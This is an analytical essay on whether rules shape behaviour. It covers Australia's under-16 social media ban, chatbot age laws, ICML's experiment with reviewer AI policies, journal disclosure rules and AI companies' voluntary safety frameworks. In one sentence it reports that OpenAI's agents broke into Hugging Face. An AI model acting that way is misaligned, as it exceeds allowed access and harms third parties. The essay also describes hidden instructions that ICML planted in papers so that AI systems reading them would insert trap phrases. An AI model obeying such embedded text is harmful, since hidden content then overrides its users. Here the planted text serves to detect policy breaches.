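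There is also little sign that families adopted a wider standard against social media, because viewing without an account does not seem to have fallen. The share of children using restricted platforms without their own account rose from about 34 to 39 per cent, as subtracting account-holders from users suggests. The share using messaging services at least daily rose from 40.5 to 52.3 per cent, and use of Pinterest rose from 16.6 to 21.8 per cent. Some of these increases could come from children who had lost their accounts, so they don't rule out a new norm. Children's use of AI chatbots did not change significantly, so there is no sign that they were replacing social media with chatbots.

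The most promising figures are for younger children. Parents of 10- to 12-year-olds reported less pressure to conform after the law, while the change was less clear among parents of teenagers. A norm could do more good at the younger age, because it is easier to delay a child's first account than to take one away.

eSafety doubts that changed beliefs will produce lasting changes in behaviour unless platforms also enforce the limit. That is plausible, since a child who thinks that most of her classmates have left TikTok will change her mind when they keep sending her videos. eSafety has an interest in this conclusion, because its job is to make the platforms comply. But Stanford University's Social Media Lab and a group of outside academics reviewed the evaluation, and the children's own answers about why they still had accounts support it.

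### Parents who no longer knew

After the law took effect, a third of parents whose children had used social media in the past four weeks were unaware of it, up from just under a quarter. eSafety says children may have become more secretive, parents may have assumed that the law had worked, or publicity before the law may have made parents unusually watchful at the time of the first survey.

The two surveys of parents and children also suggest that parents overestimated the law's effect. In the survey of 898 parents, the share who said their child had an account fell by 18 percentage points, from 49.7 to 31.3 per cent. The children in the later study reported a fall of 10 points. This comparison is only suggestive, because the surveys covered slightly different ages and the parents had to recall whether their child had an account before the law.

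If parents did overestimate the law's effect, some of the apparent change in norms is a warning sign. A mother who wrongly thinks that her daughter and her daughter's friends have all lost their accounts will feel less pressure to allow one, and she will also be less likely to ask what her daughter is doing online. Awareness declined only among parents of girls and parents of children aged 10 to 12. The latter group also felt less pressure to conform, and some of their relief may have come from overestimating what the law had done.

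When children hide accounts from their parents, the law becomes weaker and riskier. Parents are supposed to enforce the limit at home, but they can't object to an account they don't know about. A child who is breaking a family rule may also hesitate to tell them that a stranger has been messaging her. There is little evidence of harm so far, and eSafety found no change in family conflict over technology or in children's wellbeing after three months.

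### Later results, and still no fines

No platform had paid a fine by late October 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *Australia's child social media ban is failing. The Senate delayed the fix* that in July the Senate had held up the government's plan for tougher enforcement. By October eSafety had its new powers, and the maximum fine had doubled to A$109.2 million, according to InternetUA's *Австралія готує судові позови проти Facebook, TikTok та YouTube* (2026), a Ukrainian article relaying a Bloomberg report. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Social media ban* that eSafety was preparing to take Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube to the Federal Court but had not yet filed a case. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says it is complying and that it has removed access to more than 750,000 accounts.

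eSafety surveyed families again in June and July 2026, but it does not seem to have published the results yet. A smaller study from July found little change. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) describes a survey of 136 Australians aged 14 and 15, of whom 57 had lost an account and 105 had kept or created at least one. Their daily use was similar to that of another group surveyed in February 2024. That earlier survey took place before parliament passed the law, so anticipation of the limit can't have affected it. On the other hand, 14- and 15-year-olds are probably the hardest group to move, because many of them had accounts for years before the limit.

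Julie Inman Grant, who heads the regulator eSafety, says on its website that the law's effects will be measured "over generations" and that it is partly about cultural change. Patience may be reasonable, because a child who has never had an account may respond to the law quite differently from a child who has just lost one. But if the effects take a generation to measure, nobody can say for years whether the law has failed.

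A quicker test would be to count how many ten-year-olds open their first account each year. If a norm is taking hold, that number should fall, even on platforms that don't check age. eSafety plans to follow the families in its study until the end of 2027, but their children are growing up, so it would need to recruit new ten-year-olds to run this test.

### Limits on chatbots

New York's chatbot law, signed on 28 October 2026, restricts what chatbots may do with under-18s instead of banning children from having accounts. For example, a chatbot may not claim to have feelings or a personal relationship with a child. *New York bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that companies also may not offer the banned features to anyone whose age they have not checked, and that a violation can cost up to $25,000.

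The rule for unchecked users addresses the most common failure in Australia, where a 13-year-old can keep her account if the platform never asks her age. In New York, a company that never asks a user's age has to give her the restricted chatbot, and she has to pass as an adult to get the version without those restrictions. The rule doesn't fix other weaknesses, such as age checks that mistake a 13-year-old for an 18-year-old.

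California's law relies more on what companies do before a child uses a chatbot. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that the law, signed in September 2026, requires developers to assess the risks their models pose to children, show how they tried to remove them and submit to an independent audit. These requirements may be easier to enforce than an age limit, because an auditor can inspect a company's tests and records without having to catch a child using the chatbot.

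Companies have also set their own limits. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its chatbots, which play fictional characters and companions. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating whether ChatGPT users are under 18, using clues such as when they are active and how long they have had an account. Users whose age is uncertain get a more protective version, and adults can confirm their age to get the full one.

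The effect of these measures on teenagers' use of chatbots is unclear. A fall in the number of teenagers on Character.AI would not show that they talk to chatbots less, because they could move to another service or give a false age. OpenAI's figures could show how many users it had classified as minors, but not how many minors it had missed. New York's law has no track record because it does not take effect until 1 January 2027. To compare teenagers in New York before and after the law, researchers need to survey them before that date, ideally along with teenagers in a state without such a law.

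Australia's results suggest that an age limit on chatbots will have little effect on access if companies don't check ages or accept whatever age a user types in. They are a weaker guide to its effect on norms, because the two products attract children for different reasons. Social media becomes less useful to a girl when her friends leave it, but a companion chatbot is just as useful to her if nobody she knows has one. Believing that few other children use chatbots therefore gives her less reason to stop than the same belief about social media would. It may also matter less to her parents, who have little reason to fear that she will be left out, although some may worry that she will fall behind classmates who use chatbots for homework.

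Disapproval could matter more, because some children may avoid having a chatbot as a girlfriend or boyfriend, even in private, if they come to think it is embarrassing. But embarrassment could also lead children who still have one to hide it, and a child is unlikely to tell her parents about a worrying conversation with a chatbot she isn't supposed to use. New York's law forbids chatbots to encourage children to keep secrets from their parents, but it can't stop children from keeping secrets on their own. In Australia, the share of parents unaware of their child's chatbot use did not change after the social media limit, though that limit gave children no new reason to hide chatbot use.

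### Objections to age checks

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues that American lawmakers are copying methods that already failed for social media. Ambrose accepts that child suicides and other recent cases show a need for regulation, but says that requiring age checks for everyone makes adults hand over more personal information and that banning minors deprives them of a useful tool.

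The objection to bans applies less to New York's law, which would still let a 15-year-old use a chatbot to practise algebra. However, a tech industry group has warned that teenagers could lose access to tutoring tools, and the law's wording partly supports that concern. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told the Associated Press that several of the banned categories are broad or undefined. If a chatbot tutor praises a pupil's work, for example, that might count as banned flattery. A company that could be fined for each violation might find it safer to block minors altogether.

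New York requires companies to delete the data they collect to check a user's age. This reduces the privacy risk but does not remove it, because a company can lose or misuse the data before deleting it. More accurate checks also require users to reveal more about themselves. A passport is much harder to fake than a typed birth date, but it contains far more personal information.

The trade-off between accurate checks and privacy is a particular problem for people who defend age limits mainly as a way of setting norms. If a limit works mainly through the message it sends, governments could announce it and require only a typed birth date, without face scans. If it needs accurate checks, as eSafety argues, then much of its effect comes from blocking access, and users have to give up some privacy. Defenders could reply that people won't take the message seriously unless companies visibly check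 ages. That may be true, but the Australian surveys did not measure how strict the checks would have to be.

Ambrose proposes that parents mark a device as a child's when they set it up. Apps and websites with restricted content would then have to check for that mark and block the child, without collecting any other information about her. People who disagree about much else support this idea. Meta wants operating systems or app stores to supply a single age signal, and eSafety is urging platforms to accept the signals that Apple and Google have begun offering in Australia. Google's signal gives apps an age range, such as 16 to 17, and requires no identity document.

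Such a signal would help with the half of Australians who kept their accounts and whose platforms had never asked their age, because the app would receive age information automatically. But Ambrose's mark and Google's signal both depend on parents turning them on. Parents who don't know that their child uses social media or chatbots are less likely to do that, and a child can still use someone else's device.

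## Usage policies for people who use AI

Usage policies bind the people who use AI, unlike age limits, which mostly bind the companies that run chatbots. AI companies, employers, universities, journals and conferences all write such policies, but some try much harder than others to get people to notice them. Chatbot users typically accept pages of terms by ticking a box when they open an account, and journals put their rules somewhere in their instructions to authors. In 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) went much further with its *peer reviewers*, the researchers who judge which papers it should accept. ICML asked each reviewer which of two AI policies they preferred, told them which one they had to follow, and warned that it might reject their own papers if they broke it.

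Enforcement depends on who can see a breach. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can refuse requests and close accounts, although a banned user can open a new account or move to a rival. A company that releases a downloadable model can only attach a licence that forbids certain uses. To enforce the licence, it would have to hear of the misuse from someone else and then take the user to court.

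### Licences that nobody can check

*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020), an early proposal for licences that restrict how people use AI, conceded that an independent developer would struggle to enforce one against a large corporation. Developers adopted them anyway, and about 40,000 software and model repositories had one by the end of 2023, according to *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024). *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Nearly 650,000 had a licence. Of these, 12.1 per cent, or roughly 79,000, had one that restricted use, while 61.5 per cent had ordinary open-source licences.

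McDuff and colleagues describe adoption as growing, and the number of restricted models has increased. But their earlier research put the share of restricted models at over 20 per cent around the end of 2023, so unrestricted models seem to have increased faster, unless the two studies counted differently.

Wide adoption of these licences does not show that users obey them. McDuff and colleagues call tools for tracking compliance "severely lacking". Software can find a licensed model's code inside a product, but it is much worse at detecting how people use the product. So there is no good evidence that these licences have changed anyone's use of a model. They do suggest a norm among the developers who write them, because the licences for Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma models contain similar bans on harassment, as does an older licence from the BigScience project. But the people who download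 the models may never read the licences. McDuff and colleagues expect some developers to give up on tracing misuse and instead create an access barrier by making their models bad at forbidden tasks.

### A ban that reviewers had agreed to

Conference reviewers provide much better evidence, because they agree to a rule and then produce text that others can inspect. One of ICML's two policies banned AI except for incidental use in tools such as grammar checkers. The other let reviewers use AI to understand papers and polish their reviews, but not to judge the papers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with reviewers who had said they would accept either policy. The conference randomly assigned 1,008 of them to the ban and 912 to limited use, and reminded them of their policy on every paper they had to review.

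The researchers then ran 500 reviews from each group through Pangram, a program that classifies text as human-written, AI-generated or mixed. It detected AI text in 64.6 per cent of reviews under limited use and 51.8 per cent under the ban, so the ban reduced the share by a fifth.

Two other measures give very different pictures of how many people broke the ban:

| Measure of AI use | Ban | Limited use allowed |
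|---|---|---|
| Reviews that contained planted phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Reviewers who said they had used AI | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviews that Pangram did not rate as human-written | 51.8% | 64.6% |

The organisers hid instructions in each paper for any AI system reading it to use two phrases, picked at random from a list of 170,000. If a reviewer gave the paper to a chatbot and pasted the answer into her review, the phrases could identify her. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, report that this trap caught 506 reviewers who were under the ban, and that the conference rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of them. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of even one false accusation at 1 in 10,000. But the trap was public knowledge for almost the whole review period, so it mainly caught careless people.

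The 22.5 per cent comes from an anonymous survey that left out the reviewers the conference had caught, and the most highly rated reviewers were more likely to answer it. The Pangram figure could be too high or too low. The program makes mistakes, and some grammar checkers now rewrite text with AI, but a reviewer who only asks a chatbot to explain a paper breaks the ban without leaving a trace in her review. The share of reviewers who broke the ban is probably well above 1.5 per cent, but it is hard to be more exact.

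Fear of punishment may explain some of the ban's effect. If about 52 per cent of reviews under the ban contained AI text and the trap caught 1.5 per cent of all reviews, each review with AI text had a roughly 3 per cent chance of being detected. That is low, but a reviewer who was caught could lose a paper that had taken months to write.

Norm signalling probably explains little of the difference between the two groups. Everyone knew the conference had two policies, and ICML did not tell reviewers which policy their colleagues were under. A reviewer assigned to the ban therefore learned almost nothing about what other reviewers did or approved of, though she might have guessed that her assigned papers' authors had asked for it. The penalty and the feeling that she had given her word are more likely explanations. A ban on all reviewers might signal more, but this experiment can't measure that.

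The trap may also have affected trust. NeurIPS, another large AI conference, later hid similar instructions in its own papers. Sören Auer, a NeurIPS reviewer, objects in The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) that traps that presume bad faith damage the relationship reviewing depends on. Nihar Shah, who led the checks at ICML, reports "overwhelming support" from researchers who were tired of pasted AI reviews.

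### Using less AI, or admitting to less

At ICML, the difference between the two policies was 69 percentage points in the AI use that reviewers admitted, but only 13 points in the use that Pangram detected. This could mean that a ban mainly teaches people to keep quiet about using AI. But the survey did not compare randomly assigned groups, and many reviewers under the ban had asked for it because they didn't want to use AI.

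In July 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues paid 720 online crowd workers to summarise medical abstracts and directly asked a random subset not to use chatbots (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). Where the researchers took no other measures, the request lowered estimated chatbot use only from 27.6 to 24.0 per cent, while the share of workers who admitted using them fell from 15.8 to 3.0 per cent.

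That contrast is partly due to chance, because each of these groups had only about 80 people. The researchers had also made chatbots harder to use for some workers, by showing the abstract as an image or disabling copy and paste. Averaged across all these versions, the request reduced estimated use from about 24 to 19 per cent and admitted use from about 10 to 6 per cent. Admitted use still fell proportionally more than estimated use, but the gap is much smaller. Combining the request with a barrier reduced estimated use the most, to about 16 per cent.

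Self-reports also missed many users. Some workers finished impossibly fast or pasted in pieces of ChatGPT's web page along with its answer. Of 31 workers with such clear signs of chatbot use, only 11 admitted using one. If a policy makes people less willing to admit to using AI, surveys taken before and after it will overstate its effect.

### Journals that ask authors to disclose AI

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) is the largest comparison between places with and without a policy. It covers 5,114 leading journals and the 5.2 million papers they published between January 2021 and June 2025. About 70 per cent of the journals had a policy on authors' use of AI by January 2025. He and Bu estimated the share of AI writing in the papers by counting the adjectives in their abstracts, since chatbots overuse certain words. The estimated share grew by an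 average of about 4 per cent a month in journals with a policy and 6 per cent in journals without one, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.72).

This is weaker evidence of failure than the paper's title suggests. Only 27 journals banned AI, while 3,556 allowed it as long as authors disclosed it. An author who polishes her English with ChatGPT and says so has followed the rule, so there was little reason to expect less AI writing in those journals. The test also condenses five million papers into about 30 monthly growth rates for each group, so it could miss a moderate effect. He and Bu did not know when each journal had adopted its policy, and some policies may have been too new to have an effect. Authors also submit to many journals, so if policies had changed the norms of a whole field, writing would have changed in journals without a policy too.

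Disclosure is a better test, because most of these policies require it. He and Bu checked the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76, or about 0.1 per cent, disclosed that AI had helped with the writing. They estimate that in early 2025 about 40 papers showed signs of AI writing for every one that disclosed it. They could not see disclosures made in a cover letter or an online form, but only a few journals ask for those. They suggest that authors may not know the rules, or may fear that reviewers will doubt the originality of their ideas.

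The disclosure rate rose from 0.01 per cent in early 2023 to 0.43 per cent two years later. He and Bu think policies may be making some authors more open, but the rise may simply reflect the spread of chatbots. Two-thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use appeared in journals with a policy, and about 70 per cent of journals have one. Unless the full-text sample contained unusually few papers from journals with a policy, authors were no more likely to disclose AI use where the journal required it.

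Asking authors to disclose AI use when they submit may work better. The American Association for Cancer Research makes disclosure a condition of submission to its journals. Fewer than 25 per cent of authors disclosed their AI use, according to Price (2025), in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*. Compliance is poor, but if the true figure is close to 25 per cent, it is far better than one in 40.

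The same publisher banned its reviewers from using AI in late 2023. Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, found that the number of reviews with AI text then fell from 46 to 34 in a quarter. They describe this as a drop of more than 50 per cent, but their figures give 26 per cent. A change of 12 reviews could also be due to chance. In 2024 an average of 87 reviews a quarter had AI text. If the ban had an effect, it seems to have faded about as fast as the first gains from West Germany's seat-belt law. AI use might still have grown faster without the ban.

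Signed statements do not guarantee compliance either. At NeurIPS (2026), people submitting position papers, which argue for a point of view, had to attest that they had used AI for no more than light editing of the text. The organisers rejected 178 of 969 submissions (18.4 per cent), mainly on Pangram's evidence, and asked for proof that another 123 had been written by their authors. For 22 of the rejected papers, the authors had denied using AI or had not answered the question. The organisers chose cautious thresholds, so they may have missed other breaches. But they had tested how Pangram handles different kinds of AI editing on only ten passages, so some of the rejected authors may have been honest.

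### Hidden use at work and at university

Evidence from workplaces is mostly self-reported. The largest source is the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* reports that 58 per cent of the 32,000 workers surveyed used AI at work and that almost half admitted to using it inappropriately. Some had broken company policy by uploading sensitive information to public tools such as ChatGPT, according to TechInformed. Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Are your employees lying to you?* reports that more than half hid their use of AI and often presented its output as their own work.

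People rarely hide what they think everyone accepts, so this secrecy suggests that many workers expect disapproval. Policies may have created that expectation. But a worker may also hide her use of a chatbot because she fears her manager will think she is lazy or decide the company needs fewer people. A single survey can't separate these reasons or show whether workers used AI less after their employer wrote a policy.

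Universities have tried requiring students to declare their use of AI. At King's Business School in London, the coursework cover sheet included a compulsory declaration, and 74 per cent of students left it blank. Some may have had nothing to declare, but in interviews described in *Structuring Transparency* (2026), students blamed fear of academic consequences, unclear guidelines, inconsistent enforcement and the influence of other students. To them, filling in the form felt like admitting to plagiarism. In a law faculty survey cited in *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026), 71 per cent of 94 respondents said they did not indicate when they had used AI.

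These students had evidently understood that AI use was suspect, so norm signalling may have worked, but it led them to hide their AI use. Similarly, in interviews with teachers and students in *Wording Matters* (2026), students' willingness to follow AI policies depended on the stigma around AI and on whether they expected anyone to enforce the rules. Where a teacher openly allowed AI and asked only for correct citations, citing it felt routine. A university that wants honest declarations may therefore have to express less of the disapproval that it hoped would discourage AI use.

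Penalties for hiding AI use can also make disclosure the safer choice. ICLR, a third large AI conference, rejects papers for extensive use of AI that isn't disclosed. An author can avoid that penalty by disclosing the use, whereas a student at King's could reasonably fear that declaring AI use would get her into trouble.

### A clear line for people who want one

Some people want a rule and will follow it unobserved. ICML knew which policy each reviewer preferred, so Kim and colleagues could compare the reviews of people who wanted different rules:

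| Preferred policy | Assigned policy | Reviews rated human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Ban | 59.0% |
| Either | Ban | 47.4% |
| Either | Limited use | 37.0% |
| Limited use | Limited use | 29.0% |

Reviewers who had chosen the ban wrote without detectable AI twice as often as those who had chosen limited use, a gap of 30 percentage points. Among reviewers who would accept either policy, the gap between the two policies was only about 10 points. Roughly two-thirds of the 30-point gap therefore seems to come from what reviewers already wanted, and a third from the rule. This split is approximate because the samples were small.

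The policy still mattered to many reviewers who did not use AI. Of 609 who explained why, 61.7 per cent mentioned the policy. Many also gave other reasons, such as distrust of AI or a wish to form their own judgement, so some would have abstained anyway.

A policy can help such people only if they can tell what it forbids. Under limited use, 36.5 per cent of reviewers admitted to something the policy explicitly forbade, such as asking AI to identify a paper's strengths and weaknesses, compared with 22.5 per cent who admitted to breaking the complete ban. A simple ban may be easier to follow than a list of permitted tasks, although reviewers who had asked for the ban were also less inclined to break it. People who thought they might have broken the rules often blamed their workload or said they were unsure what was allowed. Journals have the same problem. One critic quoted by Bradford in The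 Scientist wants publishers to stop exempting "light editing" from disclosure, because nobody knows what counts as light.

Although every paper carried a reminder, 9.7 per cent of ICML's reviewers could not or preferred not to say two months later which policy they had been under. Someone who ticked a box to accept a chatbot's terms two years ago probably knows much less about them. The ICML results therefore show how a policy affects people who know about it, have agreed to it and risk a serious penalty, and most company terms and model licences probably have less effect.

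A usage policy gives people who want to comply a rule to follow, and the ICML experiment shows that it can also somewhat reduce AI use among people with no strong preference. But the experiment with online workers and the blank forms at King's suggest that a policy can make people who use AI anyway less open about it.

It is unclear how much good the extra compliance does. Some people surveyed at ICML complained that unenforceable restrictions "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors". A reviewer who gives up AI because of a rule is probably conscientious, and might have checked its output carefully if she had used it. Seat belts pose a similar problem, because the first drivers to wear them are those who already drive carefully. ICML's ban barely changed papers' scores or which papers the conference accepted, and the reviews written under it were slightly shorter.

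## Safety commitments that AI companies make voluntarily

When an AI company makes a voluntary safety commitment, it writes the promise, judges whether it has kept it and chooses how much to publish about the result. ICML caught some rule-breaking reviewers by hiding phrases in the papers they read, but nobody outside an AI company can set a similar trap to find out whether it tested a model as promised.

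The best-studied voluntary commitments are the eight that seven American companies made to the White House in July 2023. The companies promised to test models before release, share information about dangers, protect the models' *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) and reward outsiders for reporting flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on their models, study risks to society and support work on problems such as climate change. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024.

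### What the companies could show for their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. A company earned a point only if it had published enough evidence itself by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 52 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13 per cent.

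These scores measure disclosure as well as conduct. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company could keep the other seven without publishing evidence and get no credit for them. Suppose one company takes 24 of the 30 scored actions and publishes evidence for half of them, while another takes 15 and publishes evidence for them all. The first company has done more but scores 40 per cent, while the second scores 50.

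The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 per cent and 11 companies at zero. Some of the 11 may have good security but say little about it, because a detailed description would help thieves. Others build few models and have little to protect. Scores were also low for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, with an average of 34 per cent and half the companies at zero. Those scores probably reflect conduct rather than secrecy, because companies need to publicise a reward for it to attract reports.

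High scores can also be misleading. Companies averaged 92 per cent on marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of them made no models that produce either, and most of that half received full scores because they had nothing to mark. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84 per cent.

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent. Wang and colleagues put the September group at 45 per cent, although the individual scores they list average 43. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the two-month head start is unlikely to explain a gap of about 25 points. Six of the seven early signers also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on meeting such commitments, and those six scored highest. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 per cent, the same as several September signers. Its score suggests that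 signing early did little by itself, though one company is weak evidence. The Forum's members may have learned good practice from one another, or may have had more money and staff.

The scores don't show what companies would have done without the pledge. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, which companies also do to advertise them. To estimate the pledge's effect, researchers would need scores from before July 2023, and ideally scores for similar companies that never signed, but most of the leading American developers signed, so there are few to compare them with. Wang and colleagues suggest that, six months after making a promise, companies report what they did to keep it and whether they would have done it anyway.

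Vague wording made some of the promises easy to keep. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the first pledges, quotes Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies' safety work. He found that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, though often weakly. For example, the companies had promised to reward people for finding flaws, but the wording was so loose that a scheme could exclude many flaws in the models themselves and still comply. Similarly, OpenAI could say that it had tested GPT-4o before release, even though a whistleblower from the company said it had squeezed internal testing into one week and planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

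### How one company's policy became law

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first *safety framework* from an AI company. In these documents, a developer says how it will measure and limit the worst risks from its models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original version defined levels of capability a model might reach and the protections each level would need. If Anthropic could not put the protections in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and release. OpenAI published a framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024.

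In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments to each publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or release a model at all if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. In September 2025 California passed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act contains similar duties, as does the EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. GovAI describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for regulation in all three places.

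In about two years, a practice that one company had adopted voluntarily became a legal duty for its rivals. A norm may have formed among the companies before lawmakers wrote it into law, or the companies may have seen laws coming and published frameworks early to prepare for or influence them.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours a version of the first explanation. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. If he is right, recruits act as third-party enforcers who punish a company by working for its competitor. But Amodei gives no figures, and he has an interest in believing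 that his company improves the others.

The second explanation also has some support. When the White House announced the first pledges in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, it said it was drafting an executive order and would pursue legislation. The companies said they would keep their commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. So they had reason to expect laws even before Anthropic published its framework. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has outside experts grade the companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). According to the Index, five companies later published or updated fuller frameworks as deadlines under American and European laws approached.

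Mistral, which is French, and the Chinese company Z.ai, then called Zhipu, both promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework. In July 2026, 17 months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute was still urging both to publish a full one. This suggests that publishing had not become a strong norm, which should have led companies to keep their promise wherever they were based. Z.ai's failure fits the idea that companies publish mainly where a law requires it, but Mistral's fits less well because EU law applies to it.

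Five of the companies expanded their frameworks, but over the same period four of those five weakened their promises to pause. California's law requires a company to publish a framework and follow it, but largely lets the company decide what would make it pause. The companies were therefore doing more of what the law was about to require while weakening promises that it left to their discretion. This suggests that the prospect of law affected them more than a shared norm of restraint did.

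### Promises under strain

Reporting on new models was among the first promises that companies kept less reliably. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety report about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, saying that it was not a frontier model. OpenAI's July 2023 commitments to the White House covered models more powerful than the "current" industry frontier. GPT-4.1 was beyond the frontier of 2023 but not that of 2025, so whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on which year "current" refers to.

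The best-known retreat came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic replaced its safety framework with version 3.0. Firstpost reports that the company would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause" when a model's abilities exceeded its protections, and that it blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead contains recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports with some outside review, and commitments that depend on what competitors do.

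Some of the new promises are easier to check than the old one. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic set itself a deadline of 1 January 2027 to improve its own search for ways round its safeguards until it matched the combined results of the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for finding them. It reported success on 6 October 2026. Outsiders can at least see whether a deadline has passed, but Anthropic chose the goal and judged in its own report whether it had met it.

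Frequent revisions also make it hard for anyone to rely on a promise. Anthropic (2026) lists four more versions of the policy after 3.0, the last dated 8 July. The changes include new thresholds for models that automate AI research and for models that could help develop novel biological and chemical weapons, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August. A new threshold may be better than the old one, since companies are still learning how to measure these dangers. But a rival can't learn much about what Anthropic will do next year from a document that changed five times in under five months.

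OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute, and some companies now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A conditional promise makes sense for a company that would test longer if its rival did, as in the two-company game. But if each company waits for the other, neither pauses. Each retreat also makes the next one easier to defend. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep.

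On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Shelving a finished model is expensive, so the decision is better evidence of restraint than a published promise would be. However, OpenAI was under unusual pressure because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July and California had announced an investigation into the company in September. Fear of a lawsuit or another public failure could have led to the same decision. OpenAI also set the bar itself, and it released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

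Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Nine months earlier, the company had withdrawn its promise to pause. The pause covers releases, and Amodei still considers it infeasible and undesirable to stop developing AI. Even so, Anthropic did something close to what it had stopped promising to do. Researchers studying whether a norm of caution exists should therefore count delayed releases as well as promises, and ask why each delay happened.

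### Who can punish a broken promise

Outside groups can embarrass companies by scoring them. For the index of July 2026, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June:

| Company | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, summer 2026 | Score out of 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
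| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 |

Four of the eight companies with an earlier grade got a lower one this time, and one got a higher one. No company got better than a D+ for *existential safety*, meaning its plans for keeping control of AI systems that could threaten humanity. If poor grades put strong pressure on companies, more of them would probably have improved, though half a year is a short time and the reviewers may have become stricter as models became more capable.

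As in the White House scores, the companies that disclose more tend to get better marks. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the bottom four companies in the table, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, did not answer the institute's survey. They may have had little to report, or they may have lost marks by not reporting what they do. Several of the reviewers are known for their concern about advanced AI. Mistral objects that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights, since customers can add the controls they need to those models. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey is already affecting discussions inside companies. His evidence is that more than half of them now answer it, which shows that they care about their grades but not that they have changed how they build models.

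Employees can put pressure on a company by going public, as the OpenAI whistleblower did over GPT-4o. Anthropic has a policy that protects staff from retaliation if they report breaches of its framework. Meta has whistleblower rules too, but the index's reviewers criticised it for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Staff may also feel unable to keep a promise that they agree matters. In July 2026, senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, and asked governments to support a worldwide effort to slow the automation of AI research.

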